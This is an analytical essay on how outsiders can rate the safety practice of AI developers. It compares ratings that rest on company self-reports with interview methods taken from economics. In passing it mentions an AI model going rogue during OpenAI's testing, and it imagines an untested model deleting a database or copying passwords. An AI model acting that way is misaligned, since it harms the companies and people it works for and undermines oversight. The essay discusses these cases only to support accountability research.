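# Measuring safety practice at AI developers without relying on self-reports

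## What safety practice means and why companies' own accounts fall short

AI developers are the companies that train highly capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind; others include Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. Their safety practice is what their staff routinely do to find, reduce and respond to risks from these models. Examples include testing a model for dangerous abilities, guarding it against theft, and stopping a launch when a test goes badly. Users, insurers, investors and governments have a stake in how well this work is done, but very few of them can observe it, so most of what they know comes from the developers.

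Much of that information is in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a company's published policy on testing for severe risks and responding to them. It typically names a risk, such as help with making a biological weapon, describes the level of ability at which the risk becomes serious, and commits the company to certain safeguards before it releases a model past that level. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. It describes the tests that staff and outside partners ran, what they found, and which safeguards the company added, sometimes in more than a hundred pages.

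Frameworks, system cards, blog posts, spokespeople's statements and answers to questionnaires are all self-reports, meaning accounts of a company's practice that the company controls. Many are probably accurate, but an outsider usually can't tell which ones.

### Policy, practice and outcome

Suppose a developer has a rule that no employee may use a new model until the safety team has tested it for dangerous capabilities. The rule matters because a model can do damage inside the company, where it may have access to code and computers, well before any customer sees it.

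The policy is the text of the rule. Anyone can read it, if the company publishes it.

Safety practice is what a company does when, for example, its engineers want to use a new model for coding. Several companies could publish the same rule that a model must pass safety tests before engineers use it, but apply it differently. At one, the software that controls access blocks the engineers until the safety team has recorded a pass. At another, a manager grants a "temporary" exception in a chat message, and over some months such exceptions become the normal way to get access. At a third, the safety team runs its tests on time, but on an earlier version of the model than the one the engineers get.

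The outcome is what follows. The untested model might delete a database or copy passwords, or it might do nothing untoward at all.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before broad internal use begins, rather than after. Practice can also differ from written policy on other matters. The index's reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Conversely, a small developer might test every model carefully without having a written policy that requires it.

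Although people ultimately care about outcomes, safety practice is worth measuring because it differs between companies long before their accident records do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers each give their staff ten new models a year. Each untested model has a 1% chance of causing a serious incident, and testing first cuts that to 0.1%. The developer that skips testing has a 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, chance of getting through the year without an incident, compared with 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%, for the one that tests. Counting a year's accidents would therefore probably show no difference between them, even though one runs ten times the risk per model.

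### What the law makes developers disclose

California, New York and the European Union have each turned some voluntary disclosure into a duty.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report, which can be a system card, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also regularly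 send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, but the public has no right to see these summaries.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law. It too requires large developers to publish a framework, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

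The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way for companies to show they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign the Code's safety chapter promise to write a safety framework, give the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model before putting it on the market, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Most of this goes to the AI Office, and the public gets summaries only where publishing them would help to assess or reduce the risks.

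A disclosure that the law requires is still a self-report, because the company's own employees choose most of the tests, run them, write the summary and decide what to black out as a trade secret. SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, which makes a false sentence riskier in a required report than in a blog post. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an executive who reasonably but wrongly believes that testing always comes before internal use can say so without breaking the law.

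Some provisions go beyond self-reporting. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers, and the EU Code asks signatories to bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions. But outside evaluation helps less if the company sets its terms. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of AI developers, that companies usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can then substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what comes out.

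### How self-reports mislead

**Deliberate inflation**, the failure that people think of first, is when a company claims something it knows to be false or stages a test to give a false impression. Volkswagen did this when it fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running. There is little public proof of anything so blatant in an AI developer's safety reports. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match how those companies behaved commercially and what they wanted from legislators, and it concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable proxy for practice. The finding does not establish whether anyone meant to deceive.

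Even honest companies can't easily prove that they are honest. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They judge the top two levels infeasible for now, both technically and organisationally. The best current practice corresponds to the lowest level, where auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them.

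**Selective disclosure** doesn't require a false statement. A safety team might run twenty tests and describe only fifteen in the system card. Or the card might truthfully report that the model passed its tests for dangerous capabilities, but omit that three hundred engineers had been using it for the previous month. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely gives a test's precise conditions, or enough detail to judge whether its conclusions hold more generally or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. They also accept that many details are legitimately confidential, since publishing exactly how a safeguard works may help someone break it. Readers therefore can't treat every omission as a sign of guilt, because a responsible omission and a suspicious one can look the same from outside.

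Of the ways self-reports fail, managers' ignorance of their own organisation gets the least attention and is probably the hardest to legislate against. The executive who signs the report wrote or approved the rule about testing, and sees a dashboard with a tick beside every model. The exceptions are recorded in chat messages between people several levels down, who have little incentive to mention them. The executive sincerely reports everything they know, but the report is still wrong. Economists found a similar problem in ordinary firms, which is partly why the World Management Survey asks managers to describe what happens at work instead of asking them to rate it.

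An executive can assure the public that his company's limits held without knowing how its model was used. The Future of Life Institute recounts a 2026 exchange in which journalists pressed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on whether the company's model had played a part in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the system had been used, but maintained that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had kept the final decision. The case is only loosely analogous to a company's account of its own safety practice, since the user was a military customer with its own secrets rather than a team inside the company.

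These failures call for different remedies. Fines discourage inflation, and a legal list of required contents leaves less room for selection. Neither does much about ignorance, which can only be fixed by asking the people who do the work or looking at the records it produces.

### A dispute that documents cannot settle

In October 2026, OpenAI and David Robinson, a senior employee who had left, described the company in sharply different ways. Robinson had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He had spent three and a half years there and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Few people can have known more about how OpenAI wrote its official accounts of its safety work.

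David Robinson explained his resignation from OpenAI in an essay for The Atlantic on October 3. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes passages from it. Robinson argued that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" but that this approach stops working as models grow more capable. His example was the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices but work for a company that "sprints from one launch to the next". He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. A week later he told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI.

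In response, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models, Constantin reports. The spokesperson also said OpenAI was making sure that its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage.

The two statements mostly address different things. Robinson was describing practice, meaning how much care people take when a launch date is close. OpenAI replied with a list of improvements under way, all of which could be real even if the company were still moving too fast. Neither account depends on a missing rule, so rereading the rules won't settle the disagreement.

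The published record is not enough for an outsider to check Robinson's claims about the culture. OpenAI's safety framework sets out what should happen before a launch. The system cards report test results, and Robinson led the work on a dozen of them. They could read the same whether or not he is right, because a table of results does not show how many days the testers had, which tests they wanted to run but dropped, or whose objection a manager overruled. Checking even the simple rule about testing before internal use would require internal records: the date staff got access to each model, the date the safety team finished, and a list of the exceptions.

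Public events don't settle the question either. Constantin also reports that, in the week of the resignation, OpenAI shelved the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after it failed the company's own safety tests. Readers inclined to trust OpenAI will say that the tests caught a problem and the company acted on it, while those inclined to trust Robinson will ask how a model that failed the tests got so close to launch.

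His testimony deserves weight because of what he had access to. But it is one person's view from one team, and employees who were content with OpenAI's testing had little reason to publish an essay about it. Readers also can't tell from the word "broken" whether OpenAI is more or less careful than its rivals, or than it was a year earlier, and a rating has to make those comparisons.

### Reliability and validity

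Anyone measuring safety practice has to ask how reliable and how valid the measurements are. Reliability is how far repeated measurements of the same thing agree, and validity is how far a measurement reflects the thing it is meant to measure. Suppose a person who weighs exactly 70 kg steps on a bathroom scale three times, and it shows 67.0, 67.1 and 66.9 kg. The scale is highly reliable because the readings agree closely, but it has a validity problem because they are all about 3 kg too low. A different scale might show 64, 70 and 76 kg. Its average is correct, but its readings vary too much to trust any single one.

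Self-reports from AI developers resemble a scale that consistently reads low. Repeated weighing can show that a scale is erratic, but detecting a consistent error requires an independent check, such as a weight known to be 70 kg. The same department writes each system card in the same format, so this year's card will tend to agree with last year's, and that agreement is very little evidence of what staff do.

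Self-reports can rank companies in the wrong order, because companies have no reason to overstate their safety practice by the same amount. Equal overstatement would do only modest damage, since the order would stay the same. Suppose that on a scale from 1 to 5, developer A's true standard of practice is 3.0 and developer B's is 2.5. A is fairly candid and rates itself 3.2, while B has a better communications team and rates itself 3.5. B now ranks above A. If both companies report the same way next year, the ranking will be wrong again, even though the measure is reliable in the sense of giving consistent results.

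Validity can fail in a less obvious way, when an instrument accurately measures the wrong thing. Two careful readers might agree exactly on how thorough a system card is, but they would have measured how well the company writes rather than its safety practice.

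## What existing ratings of AI developers rest on

Several groups outside the industry publish scores for AI developers. The best-known scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on risk management, scores companies' safety frameworks. AI Lab Watch is one researcher's scorecard, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford, scores how much companies disclose. The raters rely mostly on material written by the companies themselves.

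### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a grade

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. It picked nine companies, mostly because they had models near the top of a public leaderboard or were still investing heavily in new models. It also made sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

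Its staff then collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): tests for dangerous capabilities, and how far outsiders take part in them.
- Current Harms (9): models' results on safety benchmarks, plus privacy, past incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (4): the content of the published framework.
- Existential Safety (4): plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
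- Governance and Accountability (4): company structure and whistleblowing.
- Information Sharing (10): published specifications, voluntary pledges, incident reporting and lobbying.

Most of the evidence comes from public documents such as system cards, research papers, policies, blog posts and interviews with executives. To fill some of the gaps, the institute emailed each company a 35-question survey on April 20. Sixteen questions were about whistleblowing and three were about the company's internal use of its own models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered the previous survey.

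On June 3 the institute sent the evidence to seven reviewers, most of them professors of computer science or specialists in AI governance. Each reviewer graded the domains that matched their expertise, giving every company a letter from A+ to F. The grading sheets described each grade in absolute terms but set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could base a governance grade mainly on whistleblowing and another mainly on company structure. The institute converted the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0), averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domains.

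| Company | Overall score | Grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

Averaging the domain scores gives some indicators more influence than others, even though nobody chose those weights. Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, however many indicators it has. If reviewers treated the indicators within a domain equally, each of the four under Governance and Accountability would make up 1/24 of the overall score, and each of the ten under Information Sharing would make up 1/60.

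Small differences in the scores mean very little. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised Alibaba Cloud's grade from a D- to a D, its average for the domain would rise by 0.06 and its overall score by 0.01, which is the whole gap between Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is clearly too large to explain this way. Gaps between these extremes are hard to judge because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. A domain average of 2.0 could come from reviewers who all chose a C, or from an even split between As and Fs.

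The five companies that answered the survey are also the top five. If answering were unrelated to the score, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it, but answers also give reviewers something to credit, and taking part in the survey is itself one of the ten Information Sharing indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. This was the same edition for which xAI stopped answering the survey, though the reviewers had other reasons to mark it down, including gaps in its tests for dangerous capabilities. The institute also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but it might also have found none at a company that had such a team and ignored questionnaires.

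Some of the evidence comes from outside the companies. The Current Harms domain uses benchmarks that outside researchers run, and reviewers also considered lawsuits, press investigations and a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. These sources are useful checks on the companies' own accounts, but they mostly concern how models behave and what harm followed, and provide less information about what staff do before a launch.

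The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. It finds it hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that merely discloses little. It could not assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely publish this. It also acknowledges that it may undervalue safety culture, the subject of David Robinson's disagreement with OpenAI, because it concentrates on publicly documented practices.

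The three companies in the earlier example publish the same rule on testing before internal use but apply it differently. If this method's survey asked whether they test first, an executive at each could sincerely answer yes, and even expert reviewers would have no grounds for giving them different grades.

### Scoring safety frameworks against 65 criteria

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), all from SaferAI, looked more narrowly at what the frameworks of twelve companies commit them to. They took their standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and broke it down into 65 criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Each group makes up a quarter of the overall score. Within a group, the criteria the researchers consider more important get more weight.

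One criterion is that the company should define, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. For biological weapons, it might state a number of deaths or describe a scenario it would treat as unacceptable. The scorer looks for this definition in the company's framework and gives one of seven scores: 0% if the framework never mentions the idea; 10% for a bare acknowledgement; 25%, 50% or 75% for a partial, moderate or substantial treatment; and 90% or 100% for an excellent or exemplary one. "We will" scores higher than "we may consider" because an outsider can't hold a company to something it only promised to consider.

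The researchers made 780 such judgments, one for each company on each criterion. They published the quotation and reasoning behind every score, so a company that disputes a score can point to the passage it thinks they misread. The AI Safety Index also publishes its evidence, but not each reviewer's grades.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. G42, an Emirati company, scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, and Microsoft and Amazon 18% each. xAI and Nvidia each scored 16%, the coding start-up Magic 11%, South Korea's Naver 10% and Canada's Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%.

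The researchers describe their criteria as an aspirational benchmark, drawn from industries with decades of practice, and they expected low scores. These figures therefore don't mean that Anthropic does a third of what is necessary. The 54% figure is more informative, because it shows that the typical company could triple its score by adopting only provisions that some competitor has already published. The gap is widest for governance, where the median is 20% and the best available provisions would earn 75%.

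G42 ranked third, but according to the paper itself, SaferAI helped write G42's framework. A company that takes drafting advice from the people behind the criteria will naturally meet more of them, even if no one favours it. This suggests that help with writing can easily raise a score like this.

SaferAI chose to grade companies' commitments and leave out their conduct. Its first ratings, in 2024, had used everything companies published, including system cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues dropped the system cards and papers because a framework is a standing promise, while a paper may describe something the company did once. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find problems nobody has anticipated. If its current framework doesn't mention this, an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic still does it. Large companies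 also publish far more than small ones, so counting everything would favour them.

Because of this choice, careful companies with terse frameworks will score too low relative to their actual practice, and companies that write detailed promises and break them will score too high. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, yet the company released its Grok 4 model without a model card (also called a system card). Even kept promises may be worth little, because the criteria cover whether a process exists, not how good it is. A company can earn credit for setting a danger threshold too high to catch anything, or for hiring an auditor who lacks the expertise to find problems.

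Grades for documents also go out of date when the documents change. Anthropic's 34% is for the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute says the new version replaced a commitment to pause development unilaterally with a weaker one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. SaferAI has since updated its public rankings, most recently in July 2026.

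### AI Lab Watch and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

AI Lab Watch is the work of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, who gave companies percentage scores for what they do to avert catastrophic risks. The site doesn't cover anything the companies have done since he last updated it on September 15, 2025. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post that launched the current version, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information, though he thought the numbers much better than nothing. A reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, and the same question applies to all of these ratings. Unless a percentage comes with a description of the practice that earns it, two people can agree on "50%" while picturing quite different companies.

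The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores what companies reveal about their models and does not try to judge how safe their practices are. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Some concern safety, such as whether a company discloses its risk evaluations, its measures against model theft and its protections for whistleblowers. Many cover other matters, such as how much water a company uses to train a model and how it pays the people who produce training data.

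IBM came first with 95 points out of 100, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14. The mean score was 40.69. DeepSeek, which failed the AI Safety Index, was in the same middle group as Anthropic and OpenAI. These two results are compatible, because a company can be fairly open about how it built a model and do little to make it safe.

Seven of the 13 companies wrote their own transparency reports for the index. The researchers collected the evidence on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. AI agents helped with the search, and people checked each item the agents found. Companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that effort accounts for much of the difference in scores.

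Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) concludes that transparency has deteriorated since 2024, when the mean score was 58. Part of the fall in the mean probably comes from changes in measurement. The 2025 index added new indicators and made several old ones stricter. The set of companies also changed, and in 2024 every company had submitted a report. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

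### Who supplies the evidence and who checks the scores

| Rating | Who supplies the evidence | Do companies know the criteria in advance? | Do two raters score independently? | Is agreement reported? | Tested against outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, Future of Life Institute | Mostly the companies, through public documents and a survey; also outside benchmarks and journalism | Mostly; 35 of 37 indicators come from the previous edition | Several reviewers' grades go into an average | No; individual grades are confidential | No |
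| Framework assessment, Stelling and colleagues | The companies, through their frameworks | Broadly; the criteria follow a published proposal | No; one person scores and two others review | No | No |
| AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman | Mostly the companies, through public documents | Yes, on the website | No; one author | No | No |
| Transparency index, Wan and colleagues | The companies, through their own reports or public documents | Yes; companies can write reports to fit them | Yes, in the first edition (2023) | About 85% in 2023 | No |

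Raters can reasonably tell companies the criteria, since a company can hardly improve against a standard it has never seen. But the evidence for these ratings is mainly text, which a company can write to fit the criteria. If a rating gives points for a stated risk tolerance, a policy team can write one in an afternoon without anyone at the company testing a model differently.

The checks on scoring are also limited. At SaferAI, one person scored three of the four groups of criteria and another scored the fourth, governance. Two colleagues then reviewed everything, and the team discussed differences until few remained. These discussions catch mistakes, but they also remove the disagreement that would show how much a score depends on who gave it. Double scoring, in which a second person scores the same evidence without seeing the first person's scores, preserves that disagreement. The 2023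 transparency index used double scoring, and its scorers agreed reasonably well. However, they were judging whether a company had disclosed a particular fact, which is easier to agree on than whether a safety strategy is credible.

None of the four has checked whether companies with low scores go on to have more or worse incidents. With so few companies and so few serious accidents, it would be unfair to expect much yet. This edition of the AI Safety Index also makes such a test a little harder by adding an indicator for past incidents. The overall grade now partly depends on those incidents, so a fair test would have to use later ones or leave that indicator out.

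### Why raters disagree

Investors use environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings to judge how companies handle matters such as pollution, working conditions and board independence. These ratings are decades older than those of AI developers, but they also depend heavily on what companies disclose.

In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six leading ESG raters on the same 924 firms. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, while credit ratings from different agencies correlate at about 0.99. For the ESG ratings, Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement across all the raters together, was 0.55. By convention, researchers want at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

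The economists traced the disagreement to three sources: scope, measurement and weights. Two raters of AI developers would differ in scope if one counted military contracts and the other ignored them. They would differ in measurement if both scored testing before internal use, but one gave credit for a sentence in the framework and the other wanted to see dates. They would differ only in weights if they agreed on every item but one thought testing mattered twice as much as whistleblowing.

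To separate these, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 common categories, such as water use and product safety, and averaged each rater's indicators within a category. They then estimated by regression how much weight each rater gave to each category. For any pair of raters, the difference in a firm's rating breaks down as follows:

difference = scope + measurement + weights

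The scope term comes from categories that only one of the two raters covers. To calculate the measurement term, the economists applied the same weights to both raters' scores in the categories they share, so any difference had to come from the scores themselves. The weights term is what remains of the overall gap between the ratings after subtracting the other two terms.

Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for only 6%. An alternative calculation put scope level with measurement, but weights still mattered little. Debating how many points each item deserves, as discussions of scorecards often do, would therefore have done little to reduce the disagreement. The raters differed mainly because they recorded different things about the same firm on the same subject, even when the facts were public. On whether a firm's chief executive also chairs its board,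 for example, the correlation was just 0.59. On lobbying, two raters' scores were negatively correlated, so firms that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

Some of the errors were systematic. A rater who scored a firm highly in one category tended to score it highly in others, and this "rater effect" explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. One possible cause is that analysts specialise in particular firms, so a good general impression of a firm raises all the scores they give it. Another is that some raters won't give a firm a good score on an item if it left the matching question blank, whatever its actual performance. Both could easily affect ratings of AI developers. The AI Safety Index's reviewers know which company they are grading, and Anthropic leads in five of the six domains. Anthropic may well be better at most things, but a good general impression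 of the company would produce the same pattern, and the individual grades would be needed to distinguish the two explanations.

The AI ratings already differ on how Meta compares with Google DeepMind. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The AI Safety Index gives Meta 1.32 and Google DeepMind 2.01, and AI Lab Watch gave them 5% and 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope, since the AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch also count things like safety research and system cards. The researchers liked Meta's explicit scenarios of how its models might cause harm, and marked Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

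Scope can't fully explain why the two ratings differ. On safety frameworks alone, Google DeepMind still ranks ahead in the AI Safety Index, with a C to Meta's C-, even though the Index's reviewers drew on SaferAI's indicators and evidence. The remaining difference must come from judgment, weights, or revisions to the frameworks between the two assessments. A gap of one percentage point or one notch of a letter grade is too small to mean much.

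Five companies appear in both SaferAI's assessment and the AI Safety Index. Among these five, both rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last, and they differ only on the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. This agreement may not be good confirmation of the ranking, because the two ratings share much of their evidence. If a company's framework makes the company look better than it is, it will give both sets of raters too favorable an impression.

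### The case for public evidence

The people who make these ratings know most of this and have good reasons for using public evidence. It lets readers compare companies, because every company can publish a framework and anyone can read the frameworks side by side. Readers can also check it. Someone who doubts SaferAI's score for Cohere can look up the quotation, whereas readers of a rating based on private interviews have to trust the interviewer.

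Rating companies on public information also takes less work than the alternatives. The transparency index still took its team a year, but nobody had to negotiate access, sign a confidentiality agreement or wait for a company's lawyers. The main advantage is that a company can't avoid a rating by declining to take part. Four of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index ignored the survey and were graded anyway. A rating that depended on staff interviews might have had no information on DeepSeek or Mistral, and the companies most likely to refuse may be the ones outsiders most need to know about.

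Ratings of this kind also reward disclosure, which is valuable in itself. The transparency index's mean score rose from 37 in its first edition, in 2023, to 58 in its second, in 2024. Wan and colleagues report that companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators in response to requests made for the index. Some of that progress didn't last, as the AI21 Labs figures show, but even a year of extra information is useful. Stelling and colleagues add that their criteria cover things a company ought to put in writing. On that view, a low score is a legitimate criticism even of a careful company, because regulators and the public can't hold a company to a promise it never made.

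Ratings can be useful even when raters disagree. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that ESG ratings contain real information despite the noise, especially about the relationship with stock returns. They oppose making all raters use one standard method, because that would entrench an imperfect measure, give firms a single target to manipulate and discourage the development of better measures. The same reasoning supports having several ratings of AI developers, provided that they don't all draw on the same documents.

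These are strong reasons to keep rating public documents, and a government or an investor with no other source should use the results, but they are weaker reasons to treat the scores as measures of practice. The incentive to disclose is also inconsistent. Of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, only OpenAI disclosed how its external safety testing relates to internal use of its models, indicating that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The Future of Life Institute criticised the delay and recommended that OpenAI evaluate those risks earlier. The index still ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, so the disclosure did it little harm. But the other eight companies, some of which may do the same or worse, disclosed nothing on this point and received no such recommendation.

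## How economists' interviews get past flattering self-description

In American manufacturing, a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry produces about four times as much value per worker as a plant at the 10th, according to research reviewed in *The New Empirical Economics of Management* (Bloom, Lemos and colleagues, 2014). The ratio falls to about two after accounting for machinery and other inputs. Business schools had long attributed much of the remaining gap to management, but economists had little data to test the idea. Most of the evidence came from case studies of single companies, usually chosen to illustrate a point. In the late 1990s, many of these studies praised the energy company Enron for its relentless focus on talent, before it collapsed in an accounting scandal.

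Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and colleagues wanted comparable data on thousands of firms, but didn't trust managers to grade themselves. In their World Management Survey (WMS), a manager describes how things work at the plant and a trained interviewer scores the description. The first wave, in the summer of 2004, covered 732 manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. By 2021 the dataset had grown to more than 13,000 firms and 4,000 schools and hospitals (Scur, Sadun and colleagues, *World Management Survey at 18*, 2021).

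### From a consultancy's checklist to a scoring grid

The economists took their definition of good management from the consulting firm McKinsey, whose staff had developed a guide for assessing a company at first contact. According to *Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (Bloom, Genakos and colleagues, 2012), the guide covers basic practices that the consultants could judge quickly and believed directly affected performance. The economists accepted no money from McKinsey, and for the 2004 wave they removed its 33 clients from their list of 1,353 firms to call.

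The guide covers 18 practices. The table groups them as Singapore's Ministry of Manpower (2013) does. The sample questions come from *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries* (Bloom and Van Reenen, 2007), which introduced the method.

| Area | Practices | A question from the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Introducing lean manufacturing; the reasons for introducing it; documenting and fixing problems | "How do problems typically get exposed and fixed?" |
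| Monitoring | Tracking performance; reviewing it; discussing it; acting when results fall short | "Who gets to see these KPI data?" (KPIs are key performance indicators) |
| Targets | Breadth; links between company and individual goals; time horizon; difficulty; clarity | "Do some groups get easy targets?" |
| People | Making talent a priority; rewarding, promoting, attracting and keeping good staff; dealing with poor performers | "How long would underperformance be tolerated?" |

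The list omits pricing, mergers, innovation and leadership. These matter a great deal to a business, but the economists didn't feel able to say which approach to them is better on average. People can also disagree about whether all 18 practices on the list are good. Consultants make a living by recommending practices like these, and a firm may have good reasons to promote people by length of service. Bloom and Van Reenen accept that such disagreement is legitimate, which is why they compared the scores with firms' accounts.

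Each practice has a scoring grid that runs from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The grid describes what a firm at 1, 3 and 5 does, and interviewers can also give a 2 or a 4. Because of these descriptions, two people who agree on a 3 have the same kind of firm in mind. AI Lab Watch's percentages lacked this shared meaning.

### Scoring one answer

One monitoring item, on performance tracking, is meant to test whether a firm uses meaningful measures and checks them regularly enough, according to the World Management Survey's *Overview of Management Questions across Sectors* (2010). *International Data on Measuring Management Practices* (Bloom, Lemos and colleagues, 2016) describes the interview. The interviewer starts with "Can you tell me how you monitor your production process?" and then asks what kinds of measures the manager uses and whether a visitor walking round the factory could tell how each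 person was performing. The interviewer keeps asking questions and requesting examples until they know enough to choose a score.

The grid for this item, in paraphrase, is below, with real answers that Bloom and Van Reenen published.

| Score | What the firm does | A firm that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its measures don't directly show whether it is meeting its business objectives. It tracks things ad hoc, and some processes not at all. | A US manager looks at reports only when output seems low. He last requested them about eight months ago and stopped after a week, when output recovered. |
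| 3 | It formally tracks most key indicators, and senior managers oversee this. | A US firm bar-codes every product and follows its indicators throughout production, but doesn't pass the information on to workers. |
| 5 | It tracks performance continuously and keeps all staff informed, formally and informally, with a range of visual displays. | A US firm has screens in view of every production line. The manager meets the shop floor each morning, and even stamps canteen napkins with targets the plant has hit. |

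Suppose the manager of a furniture factory answers the opening question by saying that performance is at the heart of everything the plant does, and that he monitors every process in real time. That answer could fit any score on the scale. The interviewer asks which measures he uses, and he names the number of chairs finished per shift, the share that fail inspection and the number of late deliveries, all of which the plant's software records. The interviewer asks when he last looked at them. He says that he and the production director go through the figures every Monday, and that this week they traced a rise in failed inspections to a bad batch of glue. The interviewer then asks whether a visitor could see how the plant was doing. The manager says there is a whiteboard by the packing line, but nobody has updated it since the spring.

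This answer scores a 3. The factory is well above a 1 because its managers review relevant measures every week and act on what they find. It falls short of a 5 because the workers don't learn the results. If supervisors also read out the figures at the start of each shift, a 4 would be reasonable, although the grid doesn't describe a 4 and another interviewer might still give a 3.

The manager's claim about real-time monitoring did not raise his score. On a tick-box form, though, he could truthfully have answered yes to "Do you track performance?" and, because of the whiteboard, to "Do you display results on the shop floor?" His factory would then have looked the same on paper as the one with the napkins.

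### Getting accurate answers from managers

WMS interviewers ask open questions to stop managers from working out which answer scores well. Most managers asked "Do you promote your employees on tenure?" can guess that the caller would prefer a no. They instead ask how the firm promotes people, and a manager who sees nothing wrong with promoting on tenure will probably describe doing so.

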